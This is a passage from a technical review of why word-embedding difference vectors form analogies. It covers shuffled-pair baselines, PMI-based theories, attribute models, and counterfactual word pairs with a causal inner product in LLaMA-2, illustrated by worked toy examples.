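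But using held-out pairs doesn't remove the class-level effect. The same calculation for shuffled encyclopedic pairs, with a concentration of .170, gives a held-out cosine of about .39. Reporting .43 for true pairs without this comparison would make the direction seem to fit each country's own capital much better than it does.

Held-out pairs matter even more for more flexible methods. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) joined the two vectors of each word pair end to end and looked for a matrix that maps correct pairs, but not mismatched ones, to zero. They doubled the BATS lists to 100 pairs per relation and used vectors from GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was zero for inflectional and derivational relations with all three sets of vectors, and between .45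 and .47 for encyclopedic relations.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the matrix was fitted and scored on the same pairs. With 100 one-to-one pairs and at least 300 dimensions per word, a matrix with zero error normally exists however we match the words, even if we match them all wrongly. Repeated words can make zero error impossible for equally algebraic reasons. Suppose that India goes with both Hindi and English, and Britain with English. Any matrix that turns these three pairs into zero does the same to Britain–Hindi, because

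Britain–Hindi = Britain–English + India–Hindi − India–English

The gap between the types of relation may therefore partly reflect how often words recur in the lists.

### Sorting differences by relation

If a relation has its own direction, it should be recognisable from the difference vector. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, using 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. They first clustered the difference vectors without using the relation labels. They scored the clusters with V-measure, which is 1 when clusters and relations match exactly. The word2vec vectors scored highest, at about .36.

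Pairs that differ in grammatical form were grouped much better than this overall score suggests. A single group contained about 90% of the pairs like accept–accepts. Pairs related by meaning were scattered across groups, often by topic, so whole–part pairs split into weapons, dwellings and vehicles. Collective-noun pairs such as army–ants ended up in a large mixed group that reflected the class of the second word, usually an animal, more than its relation to the first.

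Gohourou and Kuwabara (2023) report a far better result for the Google analogy pairs, which include countries and capitals, in *An Investigation on Word Embedding Offset Clustering as Relationship Classification*. With GloVe vectors, their best grouping scored .85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the sums of the two words' vectors instead of the differences scored only .29. But they didn't shuffle the pairs, and differences from countries to the wrong capitals might also group together.

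Vylomova and colleagues used shuffled pairs in their next experiment. They first trained a classifier on differences labelled with one of nine relations. It was almost perfect on new pairs from the same nine relations, with an average F-score of .97, a measure that combines missed pairs and false alarms. Then they trained a separate classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test. The classifiers accepted turn–took as a verb and its past tense, and have–works as a verb and its third-person form. They had learned which kinds of word belong in each position, but not that the two must be forms of the same verb. Only 13% of the pairs accepted as a whole and its part were correct.

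Adding shuffled and reversed pairs to the training data as examples of what to reject raised that figure to 95%. However, the share of true whole–part pairs that the classifier found fell from 96% to 84%, and the share of true collective-noun pairs fell from 74% to 41%. The difference vectors therefore contain information about the matching, at least for some relations, but a classifier may not use it unless the training data require it. These classifiers could also draw curved boundaries, so their success doesn't show that each relation has a single direction.

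A classifier can also take a shortcut by memorising words. If it is trained on animal–cat and animal–dog, it can learn to accept any pair that starts with "animal". Vylomova and colleagues therefore repeated the test with training and test pairs that shared no words. As they added more random pairs, the share of accepted pairs that were correct fell rapidly for the ordinary classifiers but only slightly for those trained with shuffled and reversed pairs. However, the classifiers trained with shuffled and reversed pairs also missed many more true pairs.

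A method can find the right word for a held-out pair even if the difference vectors of individual pairs aren't parallel. Kennedy and colleagues looked for the flat boundary that best separates the first words of a relation from the second words, and used the direction perpendicular to it. This method ignores which country goes with which capital, except in choosing how far to move. It still found held-out answers better than the average difference did on each of the 19 sets of vectors. Moving in this direction made capitals in general more likely answers, and each country's closeness to its own capital could then be enough to pick out the right one.

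### What a sound test needs

The right baseline depends on the claim. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests whether passages written by a language model differ in a consistent direction from matching human-written ones. It compares the observed difference vectors with copies in which a random subset is reversed. Unlike random vectors, these copies reflect the uneven spread of real embeddings, and the baseline suits a question about two classes of text. It would not be enough for a relation such as "capital of", because if countries and capitals formed two distant clusters, their differences would pass the test even if every country were paired with the wrong capital.

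For "capital of", a researcher could set aside a fifth of the countries and their capitals, calculate the average direction from the rest, and measure the cosine between that direction and the held-out differences, first with the right capitals and then with the held-out capitals shuffled many times. If the true pairs have no higher cosines than the shuffled ones, the direction only separates capitals from countries. Each word should appear in only one pair. The researcher should report the number of pairs and both cosines, since the gap between the cosines is the part that depends on matching each country with its own capital. The researcher should also say whether the word vectors were scaled to length 1, because scaling changes the differences. In Schluter's tests of 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, leaving out the scaling cut accuracy on the Google analogy questions from 46% to 21%.

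Instead of shuffling, one can subtract the class averages and check whether the remainders still agree. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) does this for the translation model NLLB-200, using the same concepts in 135 languages. Before the subtraction, the consistency of the difference between two concepts across languages correlated at .84 with the distance between the concepts' averages, which is the cluster effect again. After the averages for each language and each concept were subtracted, agreement between the remainders still separated all 15 pairs of related concepts from 7 control pairs.

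## Why word statistics can produce parallel differences

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other in a text. Nothing in their training rewards parallel differences, yet the differences between singulars and plurals are far more parallel for correct pairs than for shuffled ones. Schluter argued that grouping similar words together is not enough to produce this parallelism. Since 2015, several research groups have tried to derive it from the statistics of text.

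### From counts to vectors

Most of these explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than independence predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that w and c occur within a few words of each other, and p(c | w) is the probability that a word near w is c. If "crown" makes up 1 in 10,000 words of a text but 1 in 500 of the words near "king", it is 20 times as common near "king" as in the text overall, and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0 (with natural logarithms, as throughout this section). A PMI of zero means the two words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, and a negative PMI means they do so less often. The PMIs of "king" with every word in the vocabulary form a row of perhaps 100,000 numbers, and the rows for all words form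 a square matrix.

The usual version of word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the word in question and one for when it is a neighbour, or context word. For every real pair of neighbours in the text, the program draws a number k of random pairs, typically 5 to 20, and learns to tell real from random using only the dot product of the two vectors. The best possible dot product is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. Real pairs occur with probability p(w, c) and random ones k times as often as p(w) p(c), so

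**w**·**c** = log [p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c))] = PMI(w, c) − log k

Levy and Goldberg proved this in another 2014 paper. Their result means that word2vec implicitly factorises a matrix, as Allen explains in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022). It looks for two thin tables of vectors whose product is the matrix of PMI values, shifted by log k. GloVe does the same with the logarithm of p(w, c), minus one learned number for each of the two words.

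The factorisation can only be approximate, because with 100,000 words and 300 dimensions, 60 million coordinates have to reproduce 10 billion PMI values. Word2vec also changes the statistics slightly, for example by giving less weight to more distant neighbours.

### The ratio condition

In 2014 Pennington and colleagues, who created GloVe, proposed a condition on the text that would make an analogy work. Swapping "king" for "queen" should change the probability of each context word by the same factor as swapping "man" for "woman":

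p(c | queen) / p(c | king) = p(c | woman) / p(c | man)   for every word c

If "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be ten times as common near "woman" as near "man" for the analogy to hold. "Crown" can be much more common near "king" and "queen" than near "man" and "woman", as long as the ratio within each pair is the same.

Parallel differences follow in a few steps. First subtract the PMI of "king" from that of "queen" for any context word c:

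PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

The overall frequency p(c) cancels. The ratio condition makes the right-hand side the same for "woman" and "man", so the two differences between PMI rows are equal in every coordinate.

If word2vec's factorisation were exact, the same would hold for its much shorter vectors. The shift log k cancels in the subtraction too, which leaves

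**c**·(queen − king) = **c**·(woman − man)   for every context vector **c**

The difference between the two brackets is therefore perpendicular to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, meaning that they don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two differences are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for word2vec, along with the converse, that the ratio condition holds if the differences are equal.

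This condition restates the problem in terms of text rather than vectors. A theory still has to explain why real text would come close to meeting the condition for every word in the vocabulary, and why the equality still holds after compression from 100,000 dimensions to 300.

### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) concentrates on the compression. It models a text using a "discourse vector", which represents what the text is about at each moment and moves in a slow random walk. The probability of each word grows exponentially with the dot product of its own vector and the discourse vector. Words whose vectors point the same way tend to occur together because the discourse vector hardly moves between one word and the next.

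Their main assumption is that word vectors are isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions. No topic then has many more suitable words than another, and the sum that turns the exponentials into probabilities is close to a constant, Z, wherever the walk has got to. In d dimensions this gives

log p(w) ≈ |**w**|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, c) ≈ |**w** + **c**|² / 2d − 2 log Z

The squared length of **w** + **c** is |**w**|² + |**c**|² + 2 **w**·**c**. Subtracting the logarithms of the two single-word probabilities from that of the joint probability leaves only the dot-product term, so PMI(w, c) ≈ **w**·**c** / d. This would explain why a few hundred dimensions can roughly reproduce the large matrix of PMI values.

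The approximation is rough, though. Arora and colleagues note that the error in the PMI values seems to be larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question, so it could in principle ruin every analogy. They criticise earlier explanations for ignoring this. In their explanation, isotropy and the small number of dimensions reduce the effect of the error on the vectors. They also reject the common explanation that small models generalise better, because the models are never trained on analogies and so there is no reason that having fewer dimensions should improve their performance on them.

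Isotropy is also the theory's weak point. Arora and colleagues found that their own word vectors were fairly isotropic, but according to Allen, a 2017 study by Mimno and Thompson found that word2vec vectors point in roughly the same direction. The theory also gives each word a single vector, whereas word2vec learns two, and Mimno and Thompson found that the word vectors and context vectors tend to point away from each other.

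Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add a more basic objection. A theory that assumes an isotropic space, in which every direction matters equally, can't explain why some directions stand for relations. In the PMI matrix of Wikipedia, a few directions account for much more of the matrix than the rest, and the leading ones correspond to recognisable aspects of meaning.

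### Equal distances between words

Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the random walk and asked exactly which statistics would produce a parallelogram. They use a variant of PMI, the co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(x | y) × p(y | x)]

It is high when each word is common near the other. Under their assumptions it also determines the distance between the two word vectors. The squared distance is **x**·**x** + **y**·**y** − 2 **x**·**y**. If context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors, each of these products equals a shifted PMI value, up to the scale. If every word also has the same probability of occurring near itself, the terms combine into

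λ |**x** − **y**|² = constant − csPMI(x, y)

where λ is a positive number.

They prove that the differences in a set of word pairs are all equal if and only if three conditions hold. First, every pair has the same csPMI, which makes the differences equally long. Second, for any two pairs, the csPMI between the first words equals the csPMI between the second words, which makes the other two sides of the figure equally long. Third, the vectors of those four words lie in one plane, which rules out the folded parallelogram described earlier.

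The "only if" part holds, but the "if" part can fail. If a paper parallelogram is folded flat along its diagonal, its corners still lie in one plane and its sides keep their lengths, but it is no longer a parallelogram. For example, suppose France is at (0, 0), Paris at (1, 1), China at (2, 1) and Beijing at (3, 0). Both steps from country to capital have length √2, and the distances from France to China and from Paris to Beijing are both √5. These points meet all the conditions on lengths and planes, but the steps, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. The ratio condition avoids this problem because it compares the differences coordinate by coordinate, not just their lengths.

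Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theory on word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. In random word pairs, csPMI and squared distance had a correlation of about 0.5 in size, so csPMI accounted for only a quarter of the variation in distance. Across 14 categories of the Google test set, analogies were more accurate where csPMI varied less from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. These are some of the categories:

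| Category | Mean csPMI | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | −9.8 | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95% |
| Plurals | −11.8 | 0.59 | 342.5 | 88% |
| Cities and states | −10.1 | 2.98 | 4,483 | 74% |
| Opposites | −15.6 | 3.00 | 49 | 55% |
| Currencies | −15.9 | 4.01 | 19 | 9% |

The correlation of −0.70 agrees with the theory's prediction, but accuracy also depends on how close the paired words are, and a high csPMI means they are close. Across the same 14 categories, accuracy correlates almost as strongly with the mean csPMI (0.68). The −0.70 correlation could therefore reflect either equal differences or only the closeness of the paired words.

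Co-occurrence counts may explain why some relations do better than others. Word2vec's training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so the dot products of those pairs are closer to their PMI values. A country and its currency occur together so rarely in Wikipedia that adding or removing a few sentences would noticeably change their csPMI, and the factorisation also reproduces it less accurately.

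The assumption that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors is hard to defend, because it conflicts with Mimno and Thompson's finding that the two sets point away from each other. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) also shows that a PMI matrix can be factorised into two identical sets of vectors only if it has no negative eigenvalues, and the matrices of typical texts have some.

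### Pairs of words as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales allow for errors from the start and explain what each one means. They say one set of words paraphrases another if the same context words appear around both. For the analogy between man–woman and king–queen, the two sets are {queen, man} and {king, woman}. Each set has a male word and a female word, one of them royal, so the words around "queen" and "man" together should resemble those around "king" and "woman" together.

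The connection with PMI comes from Bayes' rule. For any two words a and b, and any context word c,

PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) = log [p(c | a, b) / p(c)] − dependence(a, b, c)

The last term measures how much the presence of c changes the tendency of a and b to occur together. Writing this out for both sets and subtracting gives the gap between the two sides of the analogy. The gap consists of the paraphrase error, which is zero if the contexts of the two sets match perfectly, and the difference between the sets' dependence terms.

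Allen and Hospedales point out that the dependence terms may largely cancel in an analogy, because each side contains two words. If "queen" and "man" depend on each other in much the same way as "king" and "woman" do, the difference between the terms is small even when the terms are large. When a single word paraphrases two, as "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal", nothing offsets the dependence term. The shift log k also cancels in an analogy but not in a one-word paraphrase. An earlier theory of paraphrases, by Gittens and colleagues (2017), assumed that all words are equally common, although word frequencies vary widely.

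These equations hold for any four words, whether or not they form a good analogy, so they can't by themselves explain why the errors would be small. In one worked example, Allen and Hospedales calculated the errors for "man is to king as woman is to what?" on a small corpus, and the total error was smallest for "queen". But Ethayarajh and colleagues object that nobody has shown systematically that analogies and paraphrases coincide in practice.

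Compression can also produce parallelograms that are not in the text's statistics. The PMI rows have many more dimensions than the word vectors, so two unequal differences between rows can become equal in 300 dimensions if they differ only in the dimensions that compression removes. Allen and Hospedales assume, without proving it, that word2vec's compression roughly preserves sums of vectors.

### Words as lists of attributes

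Korchinski and colleagues offer a reason text might satisfy the ratio condition. In their model, a word is a list of attributes that each take one of two values, such as royal or not, female or male, noun or adjective. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, one at each corner of a d-dimensional cube, much like Rumelhart and Abrahamson's kinship terms.

The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. How much more often two words occur together than chance predicts is then a product with one factor per attribute:

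p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they have opposite values. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI(w, c) = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log F_d

Changing a word's gender from male to female leaves the royalty term and all the others the same. The gender term rises by log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)] for every female context word and falls by the same amount for every male one. These amounts don't depend on the word's other attributes, so changing "king" to "queen" changes the PMI row by the same amounts as changing "man" to "woman", and the ratio condition holds exactly. This is still true when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, although the factors are then less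 symmetrical.

We can check this with two attributes. Let royalty have a strength of 0.5, so its factor is 1.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch, and let gender have a strength of 0.2, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" match in royalty but not in gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. The full matrix, before taking logarithms, is

| | man | woman | king | queen |
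|---|---|---|---|---|
| **man** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **woman** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **king** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **queen** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Subtracting rows of this unlogged matrix doesn't give equal differences:

woman − man = (−0.6, 0.6, −0.2, 0.2)

queen − king = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.6, 0.6)

Their cosine is only 0.6. The change from male to female multiplies each entry by the same factor in both rows, but the same factor makes a bigger absolute difference to a bigger number. "Man" and "woman" mostly occur with non-royal words, so their difference is largest there, while the difference between "king" and "queen" is largest for royal words. With logarithms, both differences become

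(−0.41, 0.41, −0.41, 0.41)

because 1.2/1.8 and 0.4/0.6 are both 2/3, and the logarithm of 2/3 is −0.41.

### How many dimensions to keep

Korchinski and colleagues compress a matrix by splitting it into patterns across the words, called eigenvectors. Each pattern has a weight, its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. They keep the patterns with the largest weights and give each word one coordinate per pattern.

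The unlogged matrix above has four patterns. The heaviest, with a weight of 4, is the same for all words. The next separates royal from non-royal words (weight 2), and the third separates female from male (0.8). The last is the product of royalty and gender (0.4), which puts "man" and "queen" on one side and "woman" and "king" on the other. With two dimensions, "king" and "queen" are the same point because the gender pattern is missing. With three, the coordinates are

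| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

and both differences are (0, 0, 0.89), so the analogy is perfect even without logarithms. The fourth dimension spoils it. The product pattern adds −0.63 to the difference between "woman" and "man" but +0.63 to that between "queen" and "king", and their cosine drops to 0.33.

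With more attributes, the unlogged matrix can fail before all the useful patterns are included. Suppose three attributes have strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The product of the first two has a weight proportional to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so this unwanted pattern comes before the third attribute. The PMI matrix has no product patterns, because its entries are sums. It has at most d + 1 patterns, and in simulations with eight attributes the analogies were perfect from eight dimensions upwards, whatever the strengths.

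Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogy questions. Vectors built from the logarithms gave more accurate answers than vectors built from the unlogged matrix, and their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions before levelling off. These results agree with the model, but accuracy is again only an indirect measure of parallelism.

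### Noise and missing words

Real word counts don't follow the formula exactly. Korchinski and colleagues added independent random errors to every PMI value, and the analogies held even when the errors were surprisingly large. This is because an attribute affects the whole matrix in a consistent way, so the weight of its pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while the weight of the heaviest pattern produced by the errors grows only with the square root of that number.

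With 256 words, for example, an attribute with a strength of 0.5 has a weight of about 141. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1, larger than any PMI value in the four-word example, produce patterns with weights of up to about 32. An attribute with a strength of 0.1 has a weight of only about 26, so it could be indistinguishable from these patterns. Keeping too many dimensions also hurts when there is noise, because the extra dimensions contain only noise.

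The model assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, but no language comes close to having them all. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues took the 4,096 possible words with 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of them and added some noise. This removed more than 97% of the matrix, but accuracy remained excellent with 12 or more dimensions. However, random removal is a favourable case. If a vocabulary had many more words for royal men than for royal women, the two attributes would be correlated, and the main patterns could mix them.

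### Removing the pairs themselves

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues tested whether king–queen and man–woman are parallel because texts often mention kings with queens and men with women. According to Korchinski and colleagues, Chiang's team removed from the training text the sentences containing both words of a pair, for all the pairs of a relation, and the analogies persisted.

The attribute model explains this. The entry for "king" and "queen" is one of thousands in each word's row, and the difference between the rows also depends on all the others, including those for "she", "his" and "beard". When Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on their Wikipedia matrix by deleting the entries for the pairs of each relation, accuracy hardly fell. In simulations, accuracy was about the same for analogies that involved the affected attribute as for the others, whether that attribute was the strongest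 or the weakest.

These results count against csPMI as the cause of parallel differences. If two words never occur together, their csPMI has no finite value, so the formula can't give the distance between them. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes that the vectors reproduce every entry of the matrix exactly. That assumption is a problem for the csPMI explanation, because compressed vectors reflect broad patterns in the matrix and can be largely unaffected by a single missing entry.

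### The order in which directions appear

The theories so far describe the vectors at the end of training. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the vectors change during training. It replaces word2vec's training objective with a simpler formula that approximates it when the vectors are short. Training with this formula can be solved exactly from the word statistics and the training settings alone, and in experiments it behaved much like word2vec.

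Karkada and colleagues find that, in the solution, the model learns one subspace at a time, each perpendicular to those before it, until it has no dimensions left. When the model is trained on Wikipedia, each of the leading subspaces corresponds to a recognisable topic. Directions for more abstract concepts emerge during training, and adding them to word vectors can complete analogies.

A missing shared direction may therefore mean only that the vectors have too few dimensions or that training stopped too early. In the four-word example, two-dimensional vectors leave out gender, although the text contains enough information to tell "king" from "queen".

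### Several senses and dependent attributes

On all of these accounts, a relation has a shared direction only if the same change has nearly the same effect on the contexts of many different words, and the vectors have enough dimensions to preserve it. A word with several senses can violate the first requirement. Suppose "guitar" makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words near "king" and near "queen" when it means a monarch, but 1 in 100 of the words near "queen" when it means the rock band. If a fifth of all uses of "queen" refer to the band, "guitar" is about 21 times as common near "queen" as near "king". This adds 3.0 to the "guitar" coordinate of the difference between their PMI rows, but the difference between "man" and "woman" has no matching increase. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the analogy between open–closed and high–low to fail for this reason, since all four words have many senses.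 Korchinski and colleagues also list words with several senses, such as "bank", among the cases their model leaves out.

The effect of one attribute can also depend on another. If a text mostly describes kings who rule and queens who are married to them, "throne" will be more common near "king" than near "queen", even if it is equally rare near "man" and "woman". The PMI then contains a term for the combination of royalty and gender, like the product pattern in the unlogged matrix, so the difference between "king" and "queen" no longer equals the difference between "man" and "woman".

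Other attributes form a hierarchy. A dog has a breed, but a country doesn't, so breed can't vary independently of whether the word refers to a dog. Korchinski and colleagues extend their model with a neutral value for words to which an attribute doesn't apply, and show that the pattern separating the attribute's two opposite values remains. But they still assume that attributes are independent, and leave true hierarchies to future work.

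Facts about the world may fit the model less well than grammar does. Pluralizing changes the contexts of most nouns in much the same way. But the contexts of "Paris" differ from those of "France" partly because of fashion and the Louvre, which have no counterpart in the difference between "Beijing" and "China". This could help explain why encyclopedic relations have low pairing consistency, although none of these theories has been tested against that measure.

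## Counterfactual word pairs in language models

A language model computes new vectors for every text, but its final step still uses one fixed vector per word. The rule that turns these vectors into predictions is simple, so we can work out how parallel differences between them would affect the model's output. Park and colleagues did this in 2023 and tested the results on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

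### From a vector to the next word

By the final step, the model has condensed the preceding text, such as "Long live the", into a single context vector **λ**. (In word2vec, by contrast, each context vector belongs to one word.) Every word in the vocabulary has an output vector **γ**. The dot product of the two is the word's score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word | text) = exp(**λ**·**γ**(word)) / (sum of exp(**λ**·**γ**) over all words)

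Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with king at (1, 1), queen at (2, 1), and the French *roi* and *reine* at (2, 2) and (3, 2). If the context vector is (−1, 0), the scores are −1, −2, −2 and −3, and the probabilities are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

When we compare two words, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = **λ**·(queen − king)

The relative probability of two words therefore depends only on the difference between their output vectors. Here the difference is (1, 0) and the result is −1, so "queen" is e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as likely as "king". The difference between *roi* and *reine* is also (1, 0), so *reine* is 0.37 times as likely as *roi*.

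### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park and colleagues found that researchers used "linear representation" in three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between counterfactual pairs share a direction. In the measurement sense, one can read the concept from the context vector with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

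The subspace sense leads to the measurement sense in one step. If every difference from a male to a female word is a positive multiple of one direction **g**, the equation above becomes

log [P(female word) / P(male word)] = α **λ**·**g**

where the positive number α depends on the pair but not on the text. The same direction therefore predicts the choice between "king" and "queen" and between *roi* and *reine*. An ordinary probe need not find this direction. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could use signs of French to predict gender, whereas the direction from word pairs would not include this correlation.

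Intervention requires more, because a vector that changes gender must not also change the language. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in the four words. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, since a word can't become both French and Russian. If **z** is the direction of a concept that is causally separable from gender, a steering vector **v** for gender must satisfy

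**v**·**g** > 0 and **v**·**z** = 0

In the toy vocabulary, **g** is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding **g** twice to the context vector gives (1, 0) and scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The most likely word is now *reine*, which has the right gender but the wrong language. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), and adding it twice instead gives scores of −1, 0, −2 and −1. This makes "queen" the most likely word, and *roi* is still 0.37 times as likely as "king". So even when the differences between word pairs are perfectly parallel, adding that difference to the context vector may change more than gender.

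### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the subspace sense on the output vectors of the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's output vector has 4,096 coordinates. They chose 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four changes of language, such as English to French, and the change from a common word to a rarer synonym.

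Park and colleagues could use a pair only if each word was a single token. "Princess", for example, consists of the tokens "prin" and "cess", so it has no output vector of its own. This left 63 pairs for plurals, 15 for countries and capitals, 11 for male and female, and only four for pronouns and their possessives. Some of these tokens also occur inside unrelated words. The French *est* ("east") is part of "estuary" and "estrange", which adds noise that they couldn't remove.

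For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs. For Austria–Vienna, they averaged the other 14 differences from country to capital, scaled the average to length 1, and projected Vienna − Austria onto it. The projection is the length of the difference times the cosine of its angle with the average. They compared these projections with those of the differences within 100,000 random pairs of tokens.

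For 26 of the 27 concepts, including country–capital, the projections of the counterfactual pairs were substantially larger than those of the random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus–seats. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) points out that the test had only 13 such pairs, covering very different kinds of part. The failure may therefore be due to this list of pairs.

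Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, though, because even shuffled pairs beat them in word2vec. Park and colleagues didn't test shuffled pairs, such as Austria with the wrong capital, so their result doesn't show that the direction leads from each country to its own capital.

The method also works only for binary concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. For example, Lee and colleagues point out that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, found in another language model, has no natural counterfactual pair.

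### Different angles, same predictions

The toy vocabulary shows how a change of coordinates can alter the angles between differences without affecting the predictions. Replace every output vector (x, y) with (x − y, y):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| queen | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| *roi* | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| *reine* | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Male to female | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
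| English to French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two changes | 0.71 | 0 |

The two gender differences are still parallel, and so are the two language differences, but the angle between gender and language has grown from 45 to 90 degrees. If we also replace every context vector (a, b) with (a, a + b), all the scores stay the same. For example, the context vector (−1, 0) becomes (−1, −1), and the scores are again −1, −2, −2 and −3.

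If we multiply the output vectors by any invertible linear map **A** and the context vectors by the transpose of its inverse, every dot product stays the same. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors doesn't change the model's probabilities either, because it shifts all the scores for a text by the same amount.

The table applies the classification by Yao and colleagues to the claims about difference vectors. Moving all the points by the same amount affects none of these claims.

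| Claim or quantity | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences are equal or parallel | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Differences lie in a subspace of a given dimension | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cosine between two differences | can change | unchanged | unchanged |
| Line that best fits the differences (first principal component) | can change | unchanged | unchanged |
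| Length of a difference or steering vector | can change | can change | unchanged |

The average difference is safer under a linear map than the best-fitting line, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. Averaging the differences and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then averaging. The best-fitting line follows the direction of largest spread, and stretching the space can change which direction that is.

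Yao and colleagues also warn against treating probes and steering vectors as the same kind of object. In the final layer, a probe for the context vector transforms like a difference between output vectors, while a steering vector transforms like the context vector itself. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so a computer can calculate their cosine, but the result is meaningful only if the researcher has chosen a way to measure angles.

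Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network, but they say a more general conclusion requires evidence that the angles stay the same across training runs.

### Perpendicular by design

Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing angles that respect meaning. They require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. An inner product generalises the dot product by inserting a matrix **M** between the two vectors, and they call it causal if

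**g**ᵀ**Mz** = 0

for any two causally separable concepts with directions **g** and **z**. The superscript means that **g** is written as a row.

The vector **Mg** is then a steering vector for gender, because its dot product with **z** is zero and its dot product with **g** is positive. Researchers can therefore use a causal inner product to convert the directions they find in word pairs into vectors they can add to the context.

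Finding **M** directly would take thousands of known concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its language reveals nothing about its gender. The dot products of a random word's output vector with the steering vectors **Mg** and **Mz** should then be uncorrelated. If **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together, this condition is

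**g**ᵀ**MΣMz** = 0

If **M** is the inverse of **Σ**, then **MΣM** equals **M**, so this condition is the same as the previous one. The estimate of the causal inner product is therefore the inverse covariance matrix, calculated from the model's vocabulary without a list of concepts.

In the toy vocabulary, before the change of coordinates,

**Σ** = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and **Σ**⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 8]

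with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying **Σ**⁻¹ by the gender direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the steering vector (1, −1) that we found by hand. The calculation succeeds because the vocabulary contains every combination of gender and language once. If we remove *reine*, gender and language become correlated, and their cosine under the new estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.

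Unlike an ordinary cosine, a cosine calculated this way doesn't change under an invertible linear map of the output vectors, because the covariance matrix changes with them. But requiring the concepts to be perpendicular doesn't completely determine the inner product. Stretching the space along one concept's direction leaves the concepts perpendicular, so each of LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions has a scale that is free to vary. Park and colleagues set all these scales to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing them. Their proof also assumes as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, far more than the 27 they tested.

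### What the causal inner product predicted

Most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. The exceptions formed sensible groups, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation was also related to three of the four language pairs, but not to French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

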